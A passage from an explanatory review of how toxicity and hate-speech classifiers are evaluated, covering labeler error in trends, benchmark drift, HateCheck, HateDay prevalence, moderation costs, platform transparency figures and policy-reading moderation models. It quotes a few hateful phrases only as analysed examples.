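Yue and Vance split the error in a trend into three parts. A trend such as the slope of toxicity on depth is a weighted sum of the labels, L(Z) = Σ wᵢZᵢ, in which comments deeper than average have positive weights and shallower ones have negative weights. The weights add up to zero. If R is the labeler's recall and F its false-positive rate over the whole collection, then

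L(f) − L(Z) = (R − F − 1) L(Z) + S₁ + S₂

where S₁ is the sum of wᵢ(fᵢ − F) over the non-toxic comments and S₂ is the sum of wᵢ(fᵢ − R) over the toxic ones.

The first part is the effect of errors that are equally common at every depth. These errors multiply the true trend by R − F, which weakens it but cannot reverse it as long as R is larger than F. S₁ is nonzero if the false positive rate varies with depth, and S₂ is nonzero if recall does. Only S₁ and S₂ can create a trend where none exists. For Haiku on the news comments, S₁ accounts for 90 percent of the distortion and the first part for 6 percent.

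In Yue and Vance's worked example, 10 percent of comments are toxic at every depth from 0 to 6, and each depth has the same number of comments. A labeler finds 80 percent of the toxic comments at each depth. It also flags 5 percent of the non-toxic comments at depth 0 and one percentage point more at each further level, reaching 11 percent at depth 6. The share of all comments it flags therefore rises from 12.5 to 17.9 percent, or 0.9 points per level, although the true rate is constant. Its Cohen's kappa is 0.58, higher than a single crowd rater's 0.43 on the news comments.

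A second labeler might flag 8 percent of the non-toxic comments at every depth. It makes as many mistakes of each kind as the first, so its kappa is also 0.58, but its labels show no trend across depths. Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 are also identical for the two labelers, because they all come from the same four totals. None of these scores can show which labeler is safe to use for this question.

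A higher kappa narrows the range of possible trends, but the range is still wide at a kappa of 0.9. At that level, a labeler that flags as many news comments as the crowd does mislabels only about 1.4 percent of the comments. If all its false positives were deep in threads and all its misses near the top, its labels would show a rise of 1.65 points per level. If the mistakes were the other way round, the labels would show a fall of 1.30. The true trend is −0.12, so even a small share of errors can hide it.

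These are worst cases, and real errors are rarely distributed this badly. On six of the seven collections that Yue and Vance analysed, labelers with a higher kappa tended to distort the depth trend less, and none with a kappa of at least 0.6 significantly reversed a trend. But kappa did not help in choosing among the seven language models. When each model flagged as many comments as the crowd, Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed most with the human labels (kappa 0.33) but distorted the trend most, while Google's Gemma 3 (kappa 0.26) did not clearly distort it.

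The standard correction for a labeler's error rates made the estimated trend less accurate. It divides the measured trend by R − F, which undoes the weakening in the first part but also enlarges S₁ and S₂. The correction changed Haiku's rise from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level. Measuring agreement separately at each depth would have exposed the problem by showing that false positives increased with depth.

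### When the same tool labels, filters and judges

In some research, the reference labels come from a classifier rather than from people. Hartmann and colleagues describe a loop in which researchers trained a model on labels from Perspective and then tested it against Perspective. Researchers also used Perspective to filter toxic text out of language models' training data and then to measure the toxicity of the models' output.

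Suppose Perspective judges 1,000 messages and makes only one kind of mistake, flagging 50 friendly messages that contain reclaimed slurs. A classifier trained on its scores learns to flag the same 50 and agrees with Perspective 100 percent of the time. A better classifier that doesn't flag them agrees only 95 percent of the time, so it scores lower. If a developer also filters such messages out of a language model's training text, the model will rarely write anything like them. Perspective then gives the model's output low toxicity scores, which look like evidence that the filter worked.

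Hartmann and colleagues base their account on a literature review and do not measure how much the loop increased any particular error, but their reasoning applies to any labeler. Replacing Perspective with a language model would not guarantee independent labels either, because different models can share a bias, as all seven did with "you".

Reference labels produced by software can also change without notice. *RealToxicityPrompts* is a collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web, each cut in two. A language model continues the first half, the prompt, and Perspective scores the continuation. The collection's creators had also used Perspective, before September 2020, to choose the sentences and score the prompts. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues scored the same prompts again in February 2023 and reported 49 percent fewer toxic ones in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity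 Evaluation in Research* (2023), although the counts in their table, 21,744 and 11,676, give a drop of 46 percent. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way.

The new scores also affected comparisons between models. HELM, a widely used benchmark, had ranked 37 language models partly by how often Perspective classified their output as toxic. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored output, one OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place, although its text had not changed. They also rescored text from UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, only months after its publication. The average toxicity of its worst continuations fell from 33.2 to 23.6 percent. A researcher who scored a new method in 2023 and copied an older method's figures from a paper could have reported progress that came entirely from Perspective's update.

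The rescoring shows that a study has to use the same version of Perspective to score all the texts it compares. After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to do this for texts without archived scores. The rescoring does not show which version was closer to human judgement, and the later one may have been more accurate.

### HateCheck: testing one ability at a time

A test can be more informative if it measures separately the abilities that an average score combines. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote *HateCheck*, a set of 29 small tests for hate speech classifiers, after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests contain different forms of hate. The other 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, as "I love immigrants" resembles "I hate immigrants". Five raters checked each of the 3,728 sentences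 in the final collection.

A December 2020 evaluation of Perspective's "identity attack" score counted anything over 0.5 as hateful. By that rule, Perspective classified 76.6 percent of the sentences correctly overall, but its accuracy varied widely across the separate tests.

| Test | Correct answer | Perspective's accuracy |
|---|---|---:|
| Direct threats against a group | Hateful | 100% |
| Harmless swearing | Not hateful | 98% |
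| Hate expressed with a slur | Hateful | 66% |
| Reclaimed slurs | Not hateful | 28% |
| Quoting hate in order to condemn it | Not hateful | 16% |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | Not hateful | 4% |

Perspective had evidently learned that swearing is often harmless, but not that negation can reverse a hateful phrase. The results are six years old and do not describe current models, but they show that an average score can hide specific failures like this one. A developer could also use them to decide which training examples to add.

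Results on harmless sentences mean little without results on hateful ones. SiftNinja, a commercial classifier, correctly labeled every neutral statement that mentioned a protected group, but it found only 9 percent of the hateful sentences, so its success on the neutral statements came mostly from rarely flagging anything.

HateCheck leaves out everything that requires context beyond the sentence. Röttger and colleagues also excluded humour, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful, and dropped sentences if more than one rater in five rejected the intended label. Each remaining sentence has one clear answer based on its text alone. The ceiling on text-only classifiers therefore does not apply, and a system could score 100 percent while failing whenever the answer depends on the speaker. Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a test shows only that a classifier lacks one particular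 weakness. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but drops reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of them, so it does not test for one of the errors where context matters most.

### Scoring against individual raters

Majority labels hide disagreement, so another approach is to ask how many raters would accept a classifier's decision. But some votes may be slips, and counting slips as opinions would exaggerate the disagreement. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) try to separate slips from opinions in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*. They define a rater's primary label as the one the rater would choose most often if asked about the same message many times.

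Suppose that a rater departs from the primary label with probability q. Asked twice, the rater gives two different answers with probability

r = 2q(1 − q)

Many datasets include repeated questions, which reveal r and therefore q. If a share p of the raters called a message toxic, the estimated share whose primary label is "toxic" is

p* = (p − q) / (1 − 2q)

or zero if that would be negative. On Jigsaw's toxicity data, q averaged 0.122. At that rate, raters would contradict themselves about 21 percent of the time. If four raters in ten call a comment toxic, p* is 0.37, so leaving the comment up would go against the settled opinion of 37 percent of them. (Gordon and colleagues estimate q separately for more and less contested comments, so this calculation only illustrates the formula.)

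Gordon and colleagues calculated that on the Jigsaw data a perfect classifier, one that reproduces every majority label, would have an AUC of only 0.73 against the raters' primary labels. The best classifiers' reported AUC of 0.95 therefore makes the problem look closer to solved than it is. Scoring against primary labels made little difference in tasks such as recognising objects in photographs. A site that removes comments on the basis of majority labels should expect many people to object, even if its classifier reproduces those labels perfectly.

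Annotators can choose different labels without always disagreeing. For *ToxiREX* (2026), annotators answered questions about toxic comments in context, then discussed why their answers differed. They often decided that both answers were correct. Their initial answers were identical for 34 to 82 percent of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, they agreed on at least 72 percent of the comments for every question. The repeated-question method would not detect such false disagreement, because each rater might give the same answer every time.

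The method also cannot restore missing context. If every rater who sees "You are an idiot" without context pictures a quarrel, the adjusted score will show complete agreement, however often people use the phrase as banter. The method does not correct for who the raters are, either. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) developed jury learning, which lets a moderator choose the composition of the group whose predicted opinions decide a case. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reports that moderators chose groups more diverse than the full set of raters, and that this changed 14 percent of toxicity decisions. Jury learning makes the choice of raters explicit, but their predicted opinions still depend on what they saw when they labelled.

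### The same words in different contexts

A direct test of whether a system uses context keeps the words fixed and changes the situation. Berezin and colleagues propose such tests as part of their stress framework, in which a system would have to distinguish the same sentence used as a joke, an insult and a quotation. A companion test would change the wording but keep the harm, for example by replacing an open threat with a coded one. They would also withhold information about the speaker or the conversation to see whether a system expresses uncertainty or sends the message to a human instead of guessing confidently.

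Such a test is stricter if a pair counts as correct only when both of its items are labeled correctly. Suppose a test has 100 sentences, each shown in one offensive and one harmless setting. A system that ignores the setting gives both versions of a sentence the same label, so it gets 100 of the 200 items right but no pairs. Tossing a coin for each item would get about 25 pairs right. The test should also include changes that ought to make no difference, such as changing the speaker's name. Otherwise, a system that reacts to every detail may look sensitive to context.

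Berezin and colleagues report no results from these tests. The closest existing evidence comes from COBRA, in which a language model invented the settings and stated them in plain words. A system that succeeds on such pairs can use a stated fact, but it may not be able to work out from a real thread that two people are friends. The pairs also can't be used to estimate how often the setting changes the answer on an actual site, because the test's builder decides how many of them to include. People still have to label each half of a pair, so the test needs its own reference labels.

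### Checking a sample by hand

To estimate how often a classifier is wrong, auditors draw messages at random from the collection or site where it will be used and judge each one after reading it in its conversation. If they check 200 randomly chosen flags and find 60 wrong, they can estimate that 30 percent of the site's flags are wrong, give or take about six percentage points. The sample should be new, because the classifier may have learned the peculiarities of an old dataset.

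The study of "you" includes a more elaborate design, Threadsafe, for measuring trends with few human labels. A statistical model first predicts the probability pᵢ that each comment is toxic, partly from the LLM labeler's scores. People then label a sample that favours comments with a large influence on the trend and an uncertain prediction. If comment i enters the sample with probability πᵢ, the estimated trend is

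Σ wᵢpᵢ + Σ wᵢ(Zᵢ − pᵢ) / πᵢ

where the first sum covers all comments and the second only the sampled ones. The second sum corrects the predictions. Dividing by πᵢ makes each sampled comment stand in for similar ones that nobody checked, so the errors of the model cancel out on average, however bad it is.

Yue and Vance simulated such audits by revealing existing human labels a few at a time. With 250 labels, the typical margin of error for the depth trend was 1.34 points per level, too wide to reject Haiku's false rise. With 1,000 labels, it was 0.54, narrow enough to reject it. Even with 8,000 labels, the margin was 0.16, still too wide to distinguish the crowd's slight fall from no trend.

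An audit is limited by its labels. If the people who check the sample see only the text, Threadsafe will accurately estimate the trend in messages that seem offensive out of context, but its margin of error will not include errors caused by the missing context. Showing them the thread only partly fixes this, since they may still not know whether two users are friends. Auditors also have to read many messages to find each missed offence, because most messages that a classifier passes are harmless.

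### What the stored labels are still good for

Out-of-context labels remain useful because they are easy to reuse. A developer can run every new version of a classifier on the same 10,000 messages overnight and see whether it has stopped recognising misspelled insults. An audit would need new judgements whenever the classifier flagged different messages.

Bad scores are also more conclusive than good ones, and can be enough to reject a classifier without labeling any conversations. A classifier's error rate against the in-context labels is at least its error rate against the single-tweet labels minus the share of tweets whose label changes in context. A classifier that is only 75 percent accurate on Menini and colleagues' single-tweet labels must therefore be wrong on at least 12 percent of the tweets in context.

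Out-of-context labels can sometimes show which of two classifiers is also better in context. The classifiers do equally well on any message for which they give the same answer, so their ranking depends only on the messages where they disagree. If one leads by five percentage points against the out-of-context labels, it will still lead in context as long as the classifiers disagree and the label changes in context on fewer than 2.5 percent of all messages. A site can check this by having people read the conversations around a random sample of the messages on which the classifiers disagree.

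## What happens on real traffic

Offensive messages are much rarer in a random sample of a site's messages than in most test sets, because test set builders searched for them. This difference alone can mean that a classifier with excellent benchmark scores is wrong about most of the messages it flags.

### Seven hateful posts in a thousand

Suppose a classifier finds 80 percent of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. The table shows the results for 100,000 benchmark posts, half of them hateful, and 100,000 posts from real traffic, 0.7 percent of them hateful.

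| | Benchmark | Traffic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hateful posts | 50,000 | 700 |
| Hateful posts flagged | 40,000 | 560 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 2,500 | 4,965 |
| Precision | 94% | 10% |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Accuracy | 87.5% | 94.9% |

The classifier has the same error rates in both columns. Its precision falls sharply in real traffic because there are 142 harmless posts for every hateful one, so the 5 percent of harmless posts it wrongly flags far outnumber the 560 hateful posts it finds. Accuracy rises, so an operator who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the classifier did better on the site than on the benchmark.

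With prevalence π, recall R and false-positive rate F, precision is

πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

If 0.7 percent of posts are offensive, the classifier can wrongly flag only 0.56 percent of harmless posts, or about one in 177, for half of its flags to be right. A benchmark with 1,000 harmless posts can barely measure such a low rate, because the classifier would make only five or six mistakes on them.

### HateDay: a random sample of one day's tweets

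The figure of 0.7 percent comes from Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HATEDAY*. They started with all the tweets posted in 24 hours in September 2022, about 375 million. After dropping retweets, they drew 20,000 at random for each of eight languages and for each of four countries where Twitter users write mainly in English. Three trained raters labelled each of the 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive (insulting or profane without attacking a group) or neutral. The hateful share ranged from 0.2 percent in Kenya to 1.7 percent in India. Offensive tweets were 2.5 times as common as hateful ones in French and 19 times as common in Portuguese.

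Tonneau and colleagues scored classifiers by average precision, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. The messages are sorted from highest score to lowest. For each hateful message, precision is the share of messages up to and including it that are hateful, and average precision is the mean of these shares. If the only three hateful messages are in 1st, 4th and 10th place, the shares are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, and the average precision is 0.60. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the prevalence of hateful messages.

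Average precision also falls as hateful messages become rarer. If the harmless messages in this example become ten times as common and the distribution of their scores stays the same, the hateful ones rank 1st, 22nd and 73rd. Average precision drops to 0.38, although the classifier separates the two kinds of message as well as before.

Across models, languages and countries, mean average precision was 87.2 percent on HateCheck (a set of tests for separate abilities), 40 percent on existing academic datasets and 9.4 percent on HateDay. A random ranking would score above 50 percent on HateCheck, where most sentences are hateful, but only about 0.7 percent on HateDay. Much of the gap could therefore exist even if the classifiers were equally skilled on all three.

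Prevalence cannot explain all the results, however. The average precision of Perspective's "identity attack" score was similar on French academic datasets (40.1 percent) and random French tweets (37.7 percent), but in Indonesian it fell from 65.5 to 11.1 percent. Tonneau and colleagues found that classifiers did better where academic datasets covered the groups that tweets attacked (a correlation of 0.76 across the 12 samples). The amount of labelled data had no clear effect. The academic datasets often lacked political hatred, which made up 66 percent of the hate in the German sample. With only 12 samples, the correlation is uncertain, particularly because the Kenyan sample contained only 31 hateful tweets.

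Two small language models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, did worse than Perspective in nearly every sample. The researchers asked each model three times whether a tweet was hateful and used the share of "hateful" answers as the tweet's score. This put the models at a disadvantage because a tweet could receive only four different scores, and average precision favors finer rankings.

### A larger sample and a narrower definition

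Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, extended the sample to 540,000 tweets from the same day and had raters apply Twitter's policy on hateful conduct. Average prevalence across the eight languages was lower, at 0.29 percent, probably mainly because the first study had counted hatred of political groups, such as "Greens are vermin", while the new definition covered groups defined by characteristics such as race, religion or gender. At this prevalence, the classifier in the first example would have a precision of only 4 percent.

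About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2 percent that the best classifier for each language scored highest. If a site flagged all the tweets in this group, about one flag in 22 would be correct. If half of all tweets were hateful and the classifier had the same recall and false-positive rate, 94 percent of its flags would be correct. The classifiers ranked tweets fairly well, even though most of their flags would have been wrong.

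Their performance still varied greatly between languages. Hateful tweets were about equally common in French (0.6 percent) and Turkish (0.5 percent), but Perspective's average precision was 0.31 in French and 0.02 in Turkish, which it did not officially support.

### What the classifiers mistook for hate

Offensive tweets that attacked no group were the largest source of false alarms. In the first study, they made up 32 percent of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample, and they outnumbered hateful tweets among these top 50 in Arabic, English and Portuguese. The classifiers apparently gave too much weight to profanity, which is common in both kinds of tweet.

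High-scoring neutral tweets included some that quoted hate, such as a question about whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". Others would have been hateful with a few letters changed. A third group, mostly replies, could not be judged on their own. One read "illegal migrants, they say it themselves", which might be an attack on migrants or a report of someone else's words. Tonneau and colleagues call this group substantial but do not count it.

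Only some of these mistakes come from missing social context. A careful reader can usually tell from the text alone that a swear word is not aimed at a religious group. HateDay's raters also saw each tweet without its conversation, so their labels can show the gap between benchmarks and traffic, but not how many labels would change if they read the threads. When the reply about migrants gets a high score from the classifier and a neutral label from the raters, both are guesses, and the thread might support either one.

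Even the most violent wording is a poor guide to intent. Tonneau and colleagues searched all tweets from that day for nine phrases that call for killing a group, such as "death to Jews", in four languages. They found 90 matches and judged only five to be real violent hate. A filter that removed every match would have been wrong 85 times, although the rest of the tweet may have made the meaning clear in many of these cases.

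### Newer language models on ordinary messages

The models in the first HateDay study date from 2024 or earlier. In the 2026 study, Tonneau and colleagues also gave random tweets, one at a time, to GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025. It found a large share of the hateful tweets only with very low precision. The prompt may partly explain this, because it instructed the model to count subtle or implicit negativity towards a group as hate, while the raters' definition required a direct attack or the promotion of violence.

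In Yue and Vance's study of news comments, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged about three times as many comments as the crowd raters did. Even if it had flagged every comment the raters did, only 35 percent of its flags would have matched theirs.

Neither result shows how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do with a well-designed prompt. But when hateful tweets are rare, any model must wrongly flag very few harmless ones for its flags to be reliable. If 0.29 percent of tweets are hateful and a model finds 80 percent of them, at least half of its flags will be right only if it wrongly flags no more than one in 430 harmless tweets.

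### Who pays for each mistake

When a site removes a harmless post, its author loses the audience for it and may lose the account after several such mistakes. This risk is higher for speakers of African American English, people who use reclaimed words, and people who quote abuse to report it. A hateful post that the site misses harms the person attacked and other members of the group who read it. The same people can suffer from both mistakes. A filter may remove a gay man's joke and miss a real threat against him on the same day, so a stricter threshold that catches more threats may also remove more of his own harmless posts.

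In the traffic example, the classifier deletes 560 hateful posts and 4,965 harmless ones. Automatic removal is worthwhile only if leaving up a hateful post is at least 8.9 times as bad as deleting a harmless one. Many people would accept that ratio for a call to burn down a mosque, but probably not for a crude generalisation about the French.

Instead of deleting posts, a site can demote them, showing them to fewer people. Suppose demotion removes 70 percent of a post's readers. If this prevents 70 percent of the harm from hateful posts and causes authors 70 percent of the loss that deletion would, the break-even ratio is still 8.9. Demotion is the better choice only if authors mind losing most of their readers much less than losing the whole post. Authors may also not notice a demotion, which makes a mistake harder to correct.

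Human review protects people who write harmless posts if the moderators judge correctly. In the example, moderators would have to read 5,525 posts to find 560 hateful ones. The hateful posts stay visible until someone reaches them, and the moderators are exposed to abuse all day. If they see only the flagged text, they also can't correct mistakes caused by missing context.

### How many posts people would have to read

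The share of all posts that moderators must read is recall times prevalence, divided by precision. Using HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues estimated that catching more than 80 percent of hateful tweets would require people to review at least 10 percent of all tweets, or 5.1 million a day for English alone. Reviewing 1 percent would catch only 20 to 40 percent of hateful tweets in most languages and countries.

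A moderator who reads 100 tweets an hour for eight hours can review 800 a day. Reviewing the English tweets would therefore take 6,375 moderators working every day, or 19,125 if three people had to judge each tweet.

Moderators have less to review if they start with the posts that most people will see. Two thirds of the hateful tweets in the 2026 study received no likes, replies or shares in their first ten minutes, while 11 percent of them received 80 percent of all such engagement. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a review queue that combined the classifier's score with early engagement. Preventing 80 percent of engagement with hate in all eight languages would cost 7.9 percent of Twitter's 2021 revenue, about $400 million a year. Reviewing 80 percent of the hateful tweets regardless of engagement would cost 16.6 percent. With the number of moderators the company reported in 2023, the queue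 would prevent about a quarter of the engagement in the six languages with staffing figures.

The simulation assumes that three reviewers check each tweet, which raises the cost, and that they recognise every hateful tweet they see. It uses engagement from the same ten minutes to order the queue and to measure the benefit. Real moderators would arrive after those ten minutes, so the estimate is useful only if early engagement predicts later engagement.

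Having reviewers read tweets in context could raise the cost considerably. At 100 tweets an hour, a reviewer has 36 seconds for each. If reading the thread raised this to three minutes, the cost of preventing 80 percent of engagement would grow fivefold, to nearly 40 percent of revenue. With one reviewer per tweet instead of three, it would be about 13 percent.

Five months after the sample day, 80 percent of the hateful tweets were still on Twitter, including some that called for mass violence. Hateful tweets had disappeared at most about three percentage points more often than otherwise similar tweets, compared with 29 points for scams and 17 for adult content. Users had deleted some of the missing tweets themselves. Elon Musk took over the company during those five months, but the old moderation team had about a month to act before he did. Failure to remove hateful tweets was evidently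 a large problem on Twitter in 2022, alongside any wrongful removals.

### What platforms disclose about automated removal

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish figures on their moderation. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers the EU from January to June 2025. The percentages below are calculated from its counts.

| Reason for removal | Posts and other content removed | Share removed automatically |
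|---|---:|---:|
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 11% |

Meta automated a much smaller share of its removals for bullying and threats than for spam. One would expect this if identifying bullying and threats depends more on who is speaking to whom, though Meta does not give that as the reason. Facebook demoted 48,115 items in connection with hateful conduct, all but 26 of them automatically.

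Facebook also uses automatic matching to find exact or near-exact copies of content it has already judged to break its rules, and it typically removes them. If the original post used a picture to attack people, someone who shares the same picture to condemn the attack could have their post removed too.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the company's first worldwide figures for precision, the share of removals that were correct. Precision was above 90 percent on Facebook and above 87 percent on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91 and 92 percent for the first half of 2026. The figures combine all of Meta's rules, including those on spam, which is much easier to recognise than hate, so they do not necessarily contradict the low precision on HateDay.

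Hateful conduct accounted for only 3.9 percent of Facebook's removals in the EU. If the worldwide mix is similar, overall precision would fall by only about two percentage points even if half of those removals were wrong. Meta also said that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of all content. Most content is harmless and never at risk of removal, so this figure, like accuracy, would look good even if the filter made many mistakes about slurs.

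Error rates can also change suddenly. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a software bug that briefly more than doubled false positives in late 2025. By March 2026 Meta was beginning to deploy more advanced AI systems for moderation and to use AI to measure how much violating content remained. If both kinds of system fail to recognise the same content, such as coded insults, the estimate will leave out posts that moderation missed.

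TikTok relies even more on automation. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2 percent accuracy for the first half of 2025, when it removed 27.8 million items in the EU. For the second half, Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* gives 112 million removals, a total that included comments for the first time. Automated systems handled 93.8 percent of these without prior human review, and TikTok later confirmed 97.6 percent of those decisions as accurate, which would leave about 2.5 million mistakes in six months. Worldwide, TikTok restored 8.4 million of the 175.3 million videos it removed in the last quarter of 2025, or 4.8 percent, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. None of these figures is specific to offensive language.

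### Appeals and reversals

Users appealed against 165 million moderation decisions in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, and platforms reversed 30 percent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The share of all decisions that were wrong may be different, because people who believe they did nothing wrong are more likely to appeal, and many others never try. The total also covers decisions under every kind of rule, not just rules about offensive language.

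Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that hears disputes between users and platforms, has published figures for hate speech. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026 and compares each decision with the platform's own rules.

| Platform's decision on hate speech | Cases reviewed | Overturned |
|---|---:|---:|
| Removed the content | 77 | 35 (45%) |
| Left reported content up | 1,433 | 1,006 (70%) |

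These cases are not a random sample. Three organisations that campaign against hate brought the disputes behind more than 1,000 of the centre's reviews of content left online, and they presumably chose clear examples. The table also leaves out cases in which the centre ruled for the user by default because the platform failed to supply the content. These rulings made up 72 percent of all the centre's decisions, and most were in disputes about suspended accounts. The percentages are therefore a poor measure of how often platforms are wrong, but the counts show that both kinds of mistake remain after a platform's own checks.

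Language was part of the problem. One of the three organisations, digiQ, reported mostly Slovak posts that automated filters had missed or that the platforms had not assessed at all, and Appeals Centre Europe overturned 84 percent of the platforms' decisions on them. The centre's rulings are not binding. It issued more than 1,000 in the three organisations' cases and knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out, so most of the posts it found hateful were still online.

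## What happens when systems are given context

Moderators reviewing an appeal can read the surrounding conversation before they decide, but the classifier used for the first decision usually had only the text. A platform can give a classifier more information in four main ways, and can combine them.

| Method | Input besides the message | Typical output | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thread history | Earlier messages in the conversation | A label for the latest message | The system may ignore the earlier messages or judge them too |
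| Structured fields | Entries such as "speaker: member of the targeted group" | A label for that combination | Somebody has to know or guess the entries |
| Written policy | The community's rules | A verdict, often with the broken rule | Rules do not reveal who is talking to whom |
| User history or network data | Past posts, or who follows whom | A score that allows for the relationship | New users have no history, and old mistakes persist |

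Prompt instructions can cancel the benefit of showing a model the whole thread. *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025) describes a system that gives a language model a private conversation and asks it to label only the last message. One of the system's prompts instructs the model to treat apparently harmful words aimed at somebody as definitely harassment, and not to overthink tone or sarcasm. By that rule, "You are an idiot" between old friends is harassment whatever they said before. Claude Haiku's bias against the word "you" also grew when it received the parent comment, although Yue and Vance told it in the prompt to rate only the reply.

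Structured fields make it easy to check how the system uses a fact, because a tester can change one entry and keep the rest fixed. Network data can fill some fields automatically. Radfar and colleagues' classifiers improved with data on who followed whom, but the author biographies in MultiPRIDE brought no reliable gain, including in Tedeschini and Fasulo's system.

When a system uses a person's history as context, a classifier's past errors can count against that person. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 19 percent of harmless messages from one group and none from anyone else. A member of that group who posts 20 harmless messages will get about four flags on average. If the next system treats those flags as evidence of hostility, it will be more likely to flag that person's next message than the same message from someone outside the group with an equally harmless history.

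### Models that read the policy

An ordinary classifier learns a site's policy from examples that people have labelled according to it. If the site changes a rule, somebody has to label new examples and retrain the classifier. A policy-reading model receives the rules as text along with each message, so the site can change a rule by editing that text.

Meta's Llama Guard, released in 2023, was an early model of this kind. It receives a list of hazard categories and a message, and returns "safe" or "unsafe" with the category. Google's ShieldGemma receives a single policy and returns the probability that the message violates it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a model that takes any policy a developer writes, reasons about it step by step, and outputs the reasoning with the verdict. It can classify one message or a full chat. OpenAI later published ready-made policies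 for it in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

Newer models try to make this faster. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a small model that accepts a custom policy and lets developers switch the reasoning on or off. Reasoning about every rule in a long policy takes time, so the model in *LPG* (2026) first picks out the rules that seem relevant, checks the content against those, and returns the rule numbers of any the content breaks.

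OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) includes a test that gives a model credit only if it classifies the content correctly under several policies at once. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3 percent, slightly above the 43.2 percent of GPT-5, a much more general model. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than a model that works from the policy alone.

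*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models apply a written policy to 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers judged each post against Bluesky's rules, and a third settled disagreements. The shortest version of the policy given to the models was 242 words long and only defined the labels. The longest was about 3,000 words and included the reasons, the detailed rules and the exceptions. Detailed rules roughly halved the number of posts the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25 percent.

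| System, on 1,000 random posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.5, full policy | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4, full policy | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6, full policy | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own moderation | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

A precision of 0.55 on random posts is far better than the classifiers achieved on HateDay, but the tests are hard to compare. Only 27 of the 1,000 posts broke a rule, so a few more or fewer would change the scores noticeably. In addition, most of Bluesky's labels concern nudity, sex and graphic images, and judging these depends less on who is talking to whom than judging insults does.

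A model that accepts a policy as input may not follow it. Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built from, and it still scored lower when given the full policy, apparently because its safety training kept it applying its original categories. Even models that followed the policy well could differ in which part they applied. When Gemma 4 labeled a post rude and Qwen 3.5 labeled it safe, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen tended to cite the exceptions.

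Local rules are even harder for models to apply. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit moderators, gave models a comment along with the community's name, description and rules, and had them approve or remove the comment. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) reports that language models given such rules are only moderately accurate and struggle with community-specific rules.

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that better models would not fully solve this problem. Volunteer moderators know things about their community that nobody has written down, and they revise its rules as they discuss difficult cases. If a model applies the rules instead, the moderators lose that practice, and they may start rewording the rules to suit the model. Neumann and colleagues conclude that language models should only assist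 people, who can be held accountable for a decision. They report no experiment, so how quickly a community would lose this knowledge remains unknown.

### Knowing the rule and knowing the facts

A model needs to know both what the site's policy allows and what happened. Suppose a site bans a slur except among members of the group it targets. A model given this rule and the message, but no information about the people, still cannot tell attacks from greetings. A model given the speaker's identity but not the rule may be able to tell them apart, but it cannot determine whether this site permits the greetings.

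*Policy Over Purpose* measures the effect of a rule by itself. Models classified 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and labelled by members of the targeted communities. The prompt either only described the task or also defined reclaimed and derogatory use. Adding the definitions raised F1 for four systems, including GPT-4o and ShieldGemma, and lowered it for two others. About 59 percent of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would be about 59 percent accurate. Only two systems were more accurate than that, both built on GPT-4o and both with the definitions in the prompt.

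The definitions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. "Reclamatory", a word that appeared only in the longer prompt, became the most characteristic word in the models' reasons for calling a use of the N-word derogatory. ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64 after the researchers added a sentence allowing reclaimed language. But its average violation probability fell for both reclaimed posts (by 0.13) and derogatory ones (by 0.06). It had mostly become more lenient, though the larger drop for reclaimed posts may mean it also got slightly better at telling the two apart.

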